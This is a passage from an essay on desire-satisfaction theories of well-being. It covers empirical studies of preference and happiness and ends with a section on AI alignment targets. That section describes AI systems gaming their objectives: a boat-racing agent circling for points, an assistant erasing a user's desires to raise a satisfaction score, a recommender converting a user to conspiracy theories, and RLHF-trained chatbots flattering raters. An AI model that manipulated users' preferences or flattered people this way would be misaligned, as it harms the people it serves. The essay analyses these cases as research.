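A genuine attraction may also last only a few minutes. In *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, Mariqueo-Russell considers a driver in a rage who strongly wants to shout at another motorist. He has also wanted for years, less intensely, to finish writing a book. If the benefit of satisfying a desire depends on how strong the desire is at that moment, shouting may do him more good than finishing the book. On this view, if his interest in the book dips on the last day, finishing it also does him much less good than it would have a few days earlier.

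A defender could say that the rage only feels strong, and that the desire to finish the book is stronger overall. Desires can be strong without being felt. Someone can forget that he wants to pay off a credit card, and most people want to keep their jobs without thinking about it. Mariqueo-Russell accepts this but thinks it only reduces the problem, because some fleeting desires really are strong and lasting ones do vary in strength.

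Heathwood handles changes in a desire's strength by treating each desire as lasting only an instant or a very brief interval, so a long satisfaction is a series of short ones. Mariqueo-Russell objects that this greatly favours activities over achievements. If each interval lasts a second, a ninety-minute game of football satisfies the desire to play 5,400 times, while reaching the summit of Everest satisfies the desire to get there once. The climber may be glad about it for years, which would help to close the gap, unless he dies soon afterwards.

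Mariqueo-Russell instead uses the average strength of a desire over its lifetime and gives it more weight the longer the person has had it. The simplest method is to multiply strength by time, but this gives too much weight to duration. Suppose the rage has a strength of 9 and lasts five minutes, while the desire to finish the book has an average strength of 4. With time measured in minutes, the rage scores 45, and the desire to finish the book scores 5,760 after one day. Mariqueo-Russell therefore proposes that each further unit of time should add less than the one before, perhaps eventually nothing. In this example, the reduction would have to begin within hours for the rage to have much weight. The theory doesn't determine the rate of reduction, so a theorist has to choose one that gives plausible results.

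The adjustment also seems to reward delay. If someone wants to go for a run at some point today, waiting until evening makes the run more beneficial because the desire has lasted longer. Mariqueo-Russell accepts this for desires that leave the timing open. Thirst is different because the person wants a drink now, and each hour without one frustrates that desire further. A harder case involves two desires that last equally long and have the same average strength, but one grows while the other fades. The adjustment treats them as equally important, though satisfying the growing desire usually feels better. Mariqueo-Russell replies that people also want to feel satisfied, and that satisfying the growing desire does more to fulfill this further want.

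Giving lasting desires more weight makes the ratio rise more when someone abandons an unsatisfied one. Suppose the woman with twelve desires lacks six of the things she wants, and one of the six is an old hope that counts three times as much as each of her other desires. Her ratio is 6/14, or about 0.43. If she gives up the hope and we stop counting it, her ratio rises to 6/11, or about 0.55. This is more than twice the gain from losing one unsatisfied desire when all desires count equally. The extra weight was meant to protect the desires people identify with most, but here it makes losing one of them look especially good for her.

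### Partly satisfied desires

The formulas also assume that getting half of what one wants is worth half as much as getting all of it. This is reasonable for someone who wants two weeks of sunshine on holiday, but not for a patient who wants an operation and gets half of one. We could treat the patient's desire as all or nothing, but then our measure of satisfaction would depend on a judgement about what half an operation is worth.

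Wants that depend on one another, such as love and excitement in Philips's example, are harder to account for. Suppose two women want both equally strongly. One has each desire half satisfied, while the other has all the excitement she wants and no love. Both have a satisfaction ratio of 0.5, but if they want a balance, the first woman is clearly better off. More excitement might even make the second woman's life worse by leaving her less time to find love.

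A theorist could add a third desire, for balance, which only the woman with some love and some excitement satisfies. If it is as strong as each of the other two, her ratio rises to 2/3 and the other woman's falls to 1/3. But the theorist needs a reason to choose that strength rather than half or double it. The natural way to find the right strength is to ask the women how they rank different combinations of love and excitement. Their answers would already show which combination each prefers, so the theorist would be choosing the third desire's strength to make the ratios match a ranking they already had.

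## What studies find when people get what they prefer

Mara and Jo each have the garden they wanted, but only Mara is enthusiastic about hers. Psychologists can measure this difference by asking people what they have and how much they want it, then checking which answers correlate with happiness. Economists have compared what people choose with what they expect to make them happier. All these studies measure well-being by asking people how they feel or how they think their lives are going, so none directly tests whether well-being consists in satisfied preferences. They are more useful for testing the evidential claim that people's preferences are a good sign of what benefits them.

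### Having what one wants and wanting what one has

In 1954 Rabbi Hyman Schachtel wrote that happiness is "not having what you want, but wanting what you have". The psychologists Jeff Larsen and Amie McKibban tested this maxim on students in *Is Happiness Having What You Want, Wanting What You Have, or Both?* (2008). They asked about 52 material items, such as a car, a stereo and a bed. Students who had a car rated how much they wanted the car they had, and students without one rated how much they wanted one, according to a press release from the Association for Psychological Science. The researchers then calculated how much each student wanted what they had, and to what extent they had what they wanted.

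The two scores can differ widely. Suppose one student owns four of the items, lacks six others, and rates her desire for all ten at 9. Another owns four items, rates them all at 3, and wants nothing else. On average, the first student wants what she has three times as strongly as the second does. But the satisfaction ratio, which is meant to measure how far they have what they want, is 36/90, or 0.4, for the first student and 12/12, or 1, for the second.

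Both scores predicted happiness, and each improved on the prediction from the other alone. MindBlog's *Happiness is* (2008) reports that happiness had a correlation of 0.36 with wanting what one has and 0.41 with having what one wants, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with simply having more of the items was 0.25. How much students wanted things overall was not reliably related to happiness, with a correlation of 0.11. Squaring the first two correlations shows that wanting what one has accounts, on its own, for about 13 per cent of the differences in happiness between students, and having what one wants for about 17 per cent.

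This modestly supports using something like the satisfaction ratio as a sign of happiness, since possessions seem to predict happiness better when we take people's wants into account. But the ratio would rate the second student above the first, and the other score would rank them in the opposite order. The list also covered only material things, leaving out health, friendship and a faithful spouse, which most people want more than a stereo.

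The results also can't show that wanting what one already has makes anyone happier, because happy people may feel more warmly about their cars. Larsen and McKibban found that wanting what one has statistically accounts for part of the link between gratitude and happiness, but that pattern doesn't establish which came first. The press release interprets the results as showing that people get used to new possessions and so enjoy them less, but a comparison between students who own different things doesn't show how one student's feelings about her car change after she buys it.

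A later paper in the *Journal of Happiness Studies*, whose abstract appears in *What's the relationship between wanting what you have, having what you want* (2010), found that people who wanted more than they had tended to have lower well-being, partly because they were more materialistic. But wanting more was associated with being less happy only among people who also did not want what they had.

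None of the four rules for computing well-being predicts this pattern. Suppose three women have satisfied desires with total strengths of 1, 6 and 54, and the strength of each woman's frustrated desires rises from 6 to 12. Under totalism, this changes no one's well-being. Under the net balance and antifrustrationism, each woman loses 6 units. The ratio falls by about 0.07 for the first woman, 0.17 for the second and 0.08 for the third, so the woman who least wants what she has loses least, although the paper found unhappiness among people like her. This suggests that using any of these rules to predict happiness will produce systematic errors. It doesn't refute the rules, since well-being on a desire theory need not match reported happiness.

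Some surveys ask people directly about the gap between what they have and what they want, instead of using a list of wants. Michalos and Kahlke (2010), as described in *Correlational findings* in the World Database of Happiness, asked 462 adults in British Columbia how satisfied they were with this gap. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer over three years was 5.46, between "a little satisfied" and "somewhat satisfied". The question is quick to answer, but it measures how people feel about the gap rather than its size.

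### Whether people choose what they expect to make them happy

A person's choice can fail to make her happier because she wanted something other than her own happiness, or because she sought happiness and misjudged how to get it. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) used surveys to study the first reason. They compared what people said they would choose with what the same people predicted would make them happier or more satisfied, so mistaken predictions could not explain any difference.

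The researchers surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. One scenario described two jobs. The first paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only about 6. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which would give them the better life by one of several measures, such as happiness or life satisfaction. To check that people weren't trying to sound consistent, the researchers asked some respondents only one of the two questions.

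On average, people's choices and predictions agreed 83 per cent of the time. Agreement varied widely between scenarios, and when the two differed, it was usually in the same direction.

| Scenario (first option or second option) | Respondents | Chose the option they expected to be happier with | Chose the first but expected to be happier with the second | Chose the second but expected to be happier with the first |
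|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | Students | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| More sleep or more income | National sample | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| More sleep or more income | Students | 75% | 1% | 23% |
| Seeing family or saving the airfare | Students | 83% | 5% | 12% |
| Selective college or sociable college | Students | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | Students | 62% | 3% | 35% |

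The student figures leave out those who expected no difference in happiness. The fruit scenario was a check on the method, because the researchers expected only enjoyment to matter there, and its few mismatches went about equally in both directions. At the other extreme, more than a third of the students would take the practical career although they expected to be happier following their passion. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, more people chose that option than expected it to make them happier.

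The students also predicted how each option would affect eleven other aspects of their lives. Their own happiness was by far the best single predictor of their choices. After accounting for it, the researchers found that sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status helped most to explain the remaining differences in their choices.

These figures help answer the empirical question that Heathwood's distinction between pursuit and attraction left open. About one time in six, people say they would choose something other than what they expect to make them happier. Whether such a choice is a poor sign of their well-being depends on why they made it. If a student gives up a sociable college to please her parents, Hausman would say that the choice isn't aimed at her own good. If she gives it up for a sense of purpose, she may think that purpose is part of her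 own good, as it is on many theories of well-being.

The mismatches may also come from error. Benjamin and colleagues cite experiments by Hsee and others, who argue that when people choose, they mistakenly give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to things that seem rational, such as the size of a payoff. On that view, the student who prefers the higher salary is making an error that she could recognise. Benjamin and colleagues' finding about purpose and family suggests that error isn't the whole explanation, but their data can't show how much of each mismatch it explains.

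### Unsteady answers and real decisions

Some of the mismatches could also be noise, since people don't always answer the same question the same way. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often this happens with the kind of moral choices that developers use to train AI systems. They described pairs of imaginary kidney patients by eight features, such as number of dependent children and years on the waiting list, and asked who should get the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six of the comparisons came up twice in every session.

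Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions over up to two weeks, responses to a repeated pair changed about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Responses were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided or when people seemed to be taking more features into account.

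These were preferences about strangers, which may be less stable than preferences about one's own life, but they make a mismatch of 17 per cent seem less surprising. Noise is a weaker explanation for the direction of the mismatches. If students had been answering carelessly, the mismatches should have been split about evenly, but 23 per cent chose the income while expecting to be happier with the sleep, and only 1 per cent did the reverse. Benjamin and colleagues also gave 230 of the students the same survey twice, weeks or months apart, to allow for inconsistent answers. This adjustment changed their estimates, but the broad agreement and the systematic differences remained.

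Keswani and colleagues also trained simple AI models to predict people's choices. The models' error rates were 5 to 16 per cent higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable, and for these people the errors increased over time. Some participants seemed to simplify their method by considering fewer features over time, while others seemed to vary at random. A model trained on one session would therefore represent people's preferences imperfectly, and whether satisfying those preferences would be good for them is a further question.

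Another weakness of hypothetical choices is that nothing depends on them. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin 2014), by the same four economists, studied a decision with serious consequences. American medical students rank the hospital training programmes, or residencies, they would like to join, and a central algorithm matches students with programmes. The algorithm is designed so that students do best by ranking programmes honestly. The economists surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools shortly after they submitted their rankings and before they knew the result.

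Each student reported her ranking of her four favourite programmes, how she expected each to affect her well-being during and after the residency, and how she rated each on nine features. The same features mattered to both rankings and expected well-being, but in different proportions. A programme's prestige and how well it suited the student's partner mattered less to expected well-being than to rankings, while social life and whether life would seem worthwhile during the residency mattered more. The students had deliberated for months and had plenty of advice, so haste or indifference can't easily explain the difference.

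Even so, when the economists compared two programmes at a time, a student often expected the one she ranked higher to be better for her well-being too. Suppose, for example, that a student's ranking gives prestige twice as much weight as social life, while her expected happiness gives social life twice as much weight as prestige. If one programme is better in both respects, it comes first on both measures. If it is 3 points better for prestige and 1 point worse for social life, it still comes first on both, by 5 points on her ranking and by 1 on her expected happiness. The two measures disagree only when the advantages are more evenly matched, such as 1 point each way.

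So preferences can be a fair guide to which of two options people expect to be better for them, but a poor guide to how much of one good would make up for losing another, which is what cost-benefit analysis usually needs. For example, a government estimating how much money would compensate people for living near an airport could get quite different answers from their choices and from their reported well-being.

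### Choices that people misjudge

The economists asked about expected well-being, but people's expectations can also be wrong. Gilbert and Ebert asked photography students to choose which of their prints to keep, and let some of them change their minds later. The students expected that this option wouldn't affect how much they liked the prints, but those who had it liked their prints less than those who didn't. In a further study, most participants wanted the option anyway.

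Gilbert and Ebert propose that people normally come to like what they have chosen, and that being able to reverse the choice interferes. A student who wants to keep her options open and gets to do so therefore satisfies one more preference but likes her print less. If well-being is enjoyment, her preference was a bad guide to it. However, the students who were stuck with their prints may have liked them partly because they were stuck, which is a mild and pleasant version of what happens to the fox. Someone who distrusts adaptive preferences might not regard their extra satisfaction as the better measure of well-being.

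*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised experiment on a choice that people make every day, whether to use Facebook. People who deactivated it for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election spent less time online and more time on other things, including watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. Their reported well-being went up. Afterwards they used Facebook much less than they otherwise would have, and they put a lower money value on it.

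Economists often estimate the benefit of a free service from how much people value keeping it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that such methods may exaggerate the benefit. If people value Facebook less after a month without it, they may have valued it more before because they misjudged what life without it would be like.

But the change in valuation has other possible explanations. The break may have weakened a habit without teaching people anything, or people may have talked themselves out of wanting something they couldn't have. This last explanation seems the least likely, because people still used Facebook less once it was available again. It is harder to tell whether people learned something or only lost a habit. The difference matters to a theorist who counts informed preferences, because the later preference should count for more only if it is better informed.

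Leaving Facebook also had drawbacks that a question about happiness might not measure. People who left knew less about the news, although they were less politically polarised. Someone who wanted to be well informed for its own sake lost something she cared about, even if she felt better. The results also don't show what would happen if everyone left together, since the participants' friends could keep using the site.

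### What reported well-being can show

All of these studies compare preferences with some kind of self-report. The kind most popular with policymakers is life satisfaction, which surveys usually measure by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, on a scale from 0 to 10. The UK Treasury uses it as its main measure when it appraises policies by their effects on well-being. In *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, Plant (2025) asks whether this measure is really an alternative to preference satisfaction.

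Plant thinks the view that well-being consists in life satisfaction is probably a form of desire theory. To judge how her life is going as a whole, a person has to form a view of how she wants it to go and compare this with how it is going. That is very close to asking whether she has satisfied her global preferences, the preferences about a whole life to which Parfit gave special importance.

The philosopher Daniel Haybron objects that satisfying a preference means actually getting what one wants, while being satisfied with life means only thinking that one has it. Plant replies that some desire theories also count only what people believe they are getting. This is a fair point about the theories, but the distinction still matters for surveys. A woman whose husband is secretly having an affair may rate her life 9 out of 10, and no survey of her alone could show that one of her strongest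 desires is frustrated.

If Plant is right, the agreement between choices and life satisfaction is weaker evidence than it seems. In the Denver survey, choices disagreed with predicted life satisfaction only 11 per cent of the time, less often than with predicted happiness. In Benjamin's residency study, the trade-offs in students' rankings were also closer to those implied by life satisfaction than to those implied by happiness. We should expect this if life satisfaction is partly a judgement of how well one's life matches one's preferences. The two measures would then agree partly because they measure the same thing, which does little to show that either tracks well-being.

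A related survey question, the Cantril ladder, asks people which step they are on if the top of a ladder is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst. Its more specific problem is that the answer is a rough version of a range-normalised score, so the woman who read about private islands might put herself on a lower step afterwards.

Plant's main objection to life satisfaction as a theory of well-being is that your well-being could change just because your standards did. Suppose you decide one day that all that matters is having studied some philosophy, which you have, and the next day that all that matters is being King of England, which you are not. If your own judgement is the final authority, your well-being fell overnight from the highest possible level to the lowest. The theory also implies that anyone could have the best possible life just by deciding that it was going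 perfectly. Plant also objects that children and some animals can't judge their lives as a whole, so the theory implies that nothing can go well or badly for them.

These objections are strong against the claim that well-being consists in life satisfaction but, as Plant accepts, weaker against using the surveys, because few people revise their standards so freely. People's answers also predict what they do. For instance, those who say they are more dissatisfied with their jobs are more likely to leave them.

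Slower changes in people's standards are a greater worry in practice. Like the widows near Calcutta, people may report that all is well because they have come to expect little. But reports don't always return to their earlier level. Easterlin (2003) argues from survey data that marriage, divorce and serious disability have lasting effects on happiness, but that an increase in income does not. If so, that is a problem for economists who infer from people's choices that having more is better.

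Other economists dispute the claim about income, but suppose it is true of one man. When he is poor, he wants ten things and has six of them. When he is richer, he wants twenty and has twelve, and he says he is exactly as happy as before. His satisfaction ratio is 0.6 both times, which matches his report, although he has twice as many of the things he wants. One explanation is that his wants grew with his income and he is no better off. Another is that his life has improved but he now judges it by a higher standard, so he calls a 6 what he used to call an 8. Researchers could test the first explanation by recording his wants each year along with his happiness. If they found that his wants had doubled, they would still have to decide whether having twelve things out of twenty is a better life than having six out of ten, and they couldn't settle that from his happiness reports.

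## What an AI system should serve

A researcher who measures well-being with a faulty formula gets a misleading number. If designers train an AI system to raise that number, the system will change people's lives in whatever way raises it most easily, which may be by changing what they want.

### Serving preferences while unsure what they are

Preferences appealed to AI researchers partly because literal instructions are a poor guide to what people want. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) recalls King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. It also describes a program that was trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game and went round in circles scoring points without ever finishing the race.

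The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a remedy in 2019. He argued that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences, but should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from what people do. The uncertainty gives it a reason to ask, which it would not have if it were certain. Suppose an assistant puts the chance that a traveller prefers the train to a flight at 70 per cent. The right booking is worth 10 to her, the wrong one −20, and having to answer a question −1. Booking the train without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1, on average, while asking first is worth 10 − 1, or 9.

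This proposal is attractive because designers don't have to decide what is good for people. The machine defers to each person about her own life, much as Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy requires. Designers can also adopt it without believing that well-being consists in satisfied preferences, since the evidential claim or respect for users would be reason enough.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call approaches of this kind "preferentist", a term they take from Baber's work on welfare. They identify four theses, and think that most work on making AI systems act as people want assumes at least two of them:

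- People's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- A system that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- A system that serves many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

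To serve someone's preferences, a machine has to infer them, and choices reveal less than one might hope. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the most common model in this field assumes that people usually choose what they prefer but sometimes slip. The probability of a choice c is:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice, and β measures how reliably the person acts on her preferences. If tea has a utility of 2 for her, coffee has a utility of 1, and β is 1, she chooses tea about 73 per cent of the time. If we double the gap between the utilities and halve β, the model still predicts 73 per cent. We therefore can't tell from her choices whether she has a weak preference that she follows fairly steadily or a strong one that she follows erratically. All four formulas for well-being use the strengths of desires, and the strengths inferred from this model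 depend partly on an assumption about β.

When an AI system serves many people at once, the usual argument is Harsanyi's theorem. If everyone, including the system, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, the people share the same beliefs, and the system prefers any outcome they all prefer, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x). The theorem doesn't supply the weights, which depend on the comparisons between people that Hausman and Barrett disagreed about.

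### The cheapest way to raise the score

An AI system that knew everyone's preferences perfectly could still change them. Suppose one serves the woman with twelve equally strong desires, six of them satisfied, and its designers tell it to raise her satisfaction ratio to 0.75 with the least effort. Satisfying one of her unmet desires takes 5 units of effort, erasing a desire takes 1, and instilling a desire for something that is already the case takes 0.5.

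| What the system does | Cost | Her ratio afterwards | Satisfied out of her original twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets her three things she lacks | 3 × 5 = 15 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 9 |
| Erases four frustrated desires | 4 × 1 = 4 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6 |
| Instils twelve satisfied desires | 12 × 0.5 = 6 | 18/24 = 0.75 | 6 |

The system erases four desires, and no mixture of the three methods would be cheaper. These costs are invented, but the result holds even if they change a lot. With the other costs fixed, the system would get her things she wants only if each one cost less than about 1.33. In practice, talking someone out of wanting a larger house takes a few conversations, while buying one takes a great deal of money. Some desires, such as the desire for a child, may be nearly impossible to erase, but a system that can choose which desires to work on will leave those alone.

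Which shortcut raises the score most per unit of effort depends on the formula. On the net balance, each unit adds 0.4 points if the system gets her things, 1 point if it erases frustrated desires, and 2 points if it instils satisfied ones. Suppose the system has 30 units to use, enough to get her all six things she lacks. If it maximises the ratio, it erases six desires, which takes 6 units, and stops because her ratio is now 1. If it maximises the total or the net balance, it uses all 30 units to instil sixty desires that are already satisfied. Antifrustrationism, like the ratio, leads it to erase desires. None of the four rules leads it to get her the six things, which is presumably what she would have asked for.

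A machine's uncertainty about her preferences doesn't remove the problem. It can ask her what she will want next year, but if its goal is to satisfy her future preferences, it can also make her want something predictable.

Scoring the system by her original twelve desires, whatever she wants later, stops it from gaining by erasing or instilling desires, but it also ignores changes of mind she has good reasons for. Under this score, only getting her three things helps, raising it from 6/12 to 9/12. Suppose that within a year the woman learns enough about two of the things she lacks to stop wanting them, and comes to want two new things. The system can get her only two things. It would choose the two she no longer wants, because they would raise her score to 8/12, while the two she now wants would leave it at 6/12.

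### When the system can change the person who judges it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a general mathematical form. Russell is one of the co-authors. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system in state s takes an action a, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function R scores what happened. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total score. Their own model adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function, so the total is:

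Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The designer has to choose which preferences θ to use for scoring at each step t. A designer who assumes that preferences are fixed never makes this choice, so the θ used depends on when the training procedure happens to collect people's reactions.

Recommender systems collect users' reactions continuously, for instance by counting clicks. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he rates the exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at 100. If leaving him alone scores zero, three rounds of exposure score −100 + 100 + 100, or 100, so over three rounds or more the system scores highest by converting him. This can happen even if nobody designs the system to manipulate Bob, because his later reactions count as much as his earlier ones and high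 ratings are easier to get once he is converted.

They also prove a more general result for people who can change once and irreversibly. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. For example, a change that loses 1,000 points once and then gains 1 point a day makes up the loss in under three years.

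Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason, but a longer horizon also makes converting Bob worthwhile.

Designers could instead learn a person's preferences once and then train a system to serve them. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns what he values. The chatbot may go on encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have questioned them. And if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will act to keep him one.

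Serving someone's initial preferences can also lead a system to change them. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him to become one. He will hate it, but the assistant will keep him there because his former self would have approved.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what such a system should maximise.

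| Notion | Whose ratings count | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Ignores every earlier objection, so it rewards influence even more |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks preferences in, and can still change them, as with Derek |
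| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on those preferences, and still fails Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
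| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, resembles final reward. People compare the chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. The raters judge each answer after reading it, so an answer can score well by flattering them or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues suggest this helps explain why chatbots flatter people.

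ParetoUD is their own proposal, and the most careful of the eight. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that every reward function the person could come to have must rate the system's policy at least as high as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here π is the policy, π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, and EU_θ is the expected total score according to θ. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one possible self without making it worse for another.

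This works well for the woman with twelve desires, if each possible version of her counts how many things on her own list she has. Getting her three things she lacks helps by her original list, and does no harm by the shorter list she would have if some desires were erased or the longer one she would have if new ones were instilled. Erasing desires gets her nothing on any of the lists. But for Bob, only inaction passes, because any exposure to conspiracy theories is worse than doing nothing by his present ratings, and withholding them is no better.

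ParetoUD also lets possible selves that nobody has any reason to create rule out good options. Suppose a tutoring system could, if it tried, teach a child to despise mathematics. The child who despised mathematics would rate lessons below no lessons, and under ParetoUD that rating would rule out teaching the actual child, who enjoys them. A designer could exclude such selves from the comparison, but would then have to judge which ways of changing are legitimate, a judgment ParetoUD was supposed to avoid.

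The examples don't prove that every notion must fail, and one that fails in a toy case may do well in most real ones. A deeper problem, which Carroll and colleagues also observe, is that the same numbers and formal structure can describe influence that seems welcome. Suppose Bob now hates the idea of opera but would love it after a few evenings. Many people would be glad that a friend had dragged him along. The satisfaction ratio can't distinguish welcome influence from unwelcome influence either.

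Carroll and colleagues still end with cautious optimism, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count when someone changes.

### Limits on how preferences change

A later proposal accepts that AI systems will influence what people want and tries to limit how. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would have a system maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being over the whole course of its dealings with them, subject to five limits:

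- **Inner coherence:** the system may not cause too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, the person may not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- **Bounded influence:** preferences may not move too far or too fast from the course they would have taken under a chosen baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences may not increase.
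- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it should keep that person's options open.

Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. That isn't quite right, because inaction fails whenever some other policy is better for one possible self and worse for none. But they are right that such policies may be rare in practice.

Some of their own limits protect people more than others. A system could meet the coherence and endorsement requirements by changing someone thoroughly enough. A cult member who wants only to obey has few inner conflicts, and Bob will look back on his conversion with approval. The rule about factual errors would help Bob, assuming the conspiracy theories are false, but it wouldn't protect a woman whose desires a system erased without telling her anything untrue.

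Bounded influence helps her more. Suppose her system estimates well-being by the satisfaction ratio, and its designers let it change at most two of her desires. Erasing two is still easier than getting her anything she wants, so the system erases two and raises her ratio to 6/10. After that, it can raise the ratio further only by getting her things she wants. The limit reduces the damage, but the system still has an incentive to erase as many desires as it is allowed.

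A numerical limit also treats good and bad influence alike, even though a good teacher may change a pupil's interests a great deal. Kanwal and Tran therefore let the baseline vary, so designers might compare an educational system with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. This is sensible, but designers now make much of the judgement about which influence is acceptable when they choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention works poorly when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They do not settle how to measure changes in preference or where to set the limits.

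### The standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target. They argue that an AI system should meet the standards of the role it fills, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, they still allow a system to maximise a reward function learned from preferences. In these tasks, people are usually willing to trade price against quality or time against comfort. A general-purpose assistant deals with a person's whole life over many years, so they argue that it should instead live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

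Their ideal assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants, or assume that a preference from one part of life carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it informs the person and leaves the decision to them. It recognises that people's values can matter more than their immediate requests, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also refuses to help someone harm other people.

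Judging an AI system by the standards of its role explains what is wrong with erasing the woman's desires. An assistant who talked a client out of four ambitions to make his own job easier would be a bad assistant, however contented the client became. The role rules out this method, even if it is easy. Roles also differ in ways that a single limit on influence would miss. We expect a tutor, but not a travel agent, to change what interests us. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may focus on holistic care and physicians on accurate diagnosis. If designers simply pooled the two groups' feedback, this difference could disappear.

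Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that developers already train chatbots partly in this way, but call it learning human preferences. The people who compare a chatbot's answers often judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they would enjoy more. Their judgements are evidence about a standard, much as Hausman and McPherson treat preferences as evidence about welfare.

The proposal still depends on a distinction that nobody has drawn precisely. A good assistant lets a person's values grow in acceptable ways without manipulating the person, but Carroll and colleagues had difficulty saying which changes are acceptable. Roles help because people have long experience of particular cases. Most of us can recognise a doctor who frightens patients into treatment, even if we couldn't define manipulation. We have less experience with a companion that talks to someone every day for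 ten years.

The standards of a role can also be unjust. For a long time, many people thought that a good wife obeyed her husband, and wives often agreed. Negotiation among everyone affected is meant to prevent unjust standards, but someone like Jayamma, who didn't complain about her pay at the brick kiln, might accept one that served her badly.

### Interests, values and flourishing

Another option is to serve what is good for people instead of what they want. Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. He objects that revealed preferences, the ones people show by their behaviour, may harm the person who has them, may be about controlling or hurting others, and may have adapted to deprivation. Informed preferences can still have the first two faults.

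By interests, Gabriel means a person's well-being, which includes health, security, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth. A system that served these interests would have no reason to erase the woman's desires, since that wouldn't make her healthier or better educated. But it might have little reason to get her the three things she lacks, if they were a piano, a boat and a season ticket. Gabriel says that people disagree about well-being only within fairly narrow limits. That is plausible for what belongs on the list, but not for how much each item matters, as Rob and Paul's disagreement about wealth showed.

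Gabriel calls this target incomplete for a different reason. Stealing may be in a person's interest, but that doesn't entitle them to steal or to have a machine do it for them. A system that affects many people also needs principles for weighing their interests and for deciding whether animals and future generations count. He therefore favours aligning the system with values, meaning what an individual or society believes it morally ought to do. Since people disagree about morality, he thinks the central task is to find fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse.

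Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that developers have focused too much on preventing harm. A chatbot can pass every safety test and still leave its users no better off. They point out that people may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to understanding, so training on preferences can work against what users ultimately want. They would add human flourishing as a goal, without defining it by any one theory. They list pleasure, satisfied desires, objective goods and the development of human capacities, and recommend considering how these affect one another.

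This combination is reasonable as a research programme, but it gives no guidance when its parts conflict. If the woman's desires fade and she becomes more cheerful, her pleasure rises but her achievements may fall, and someone still has to decide whether that is an improvement.

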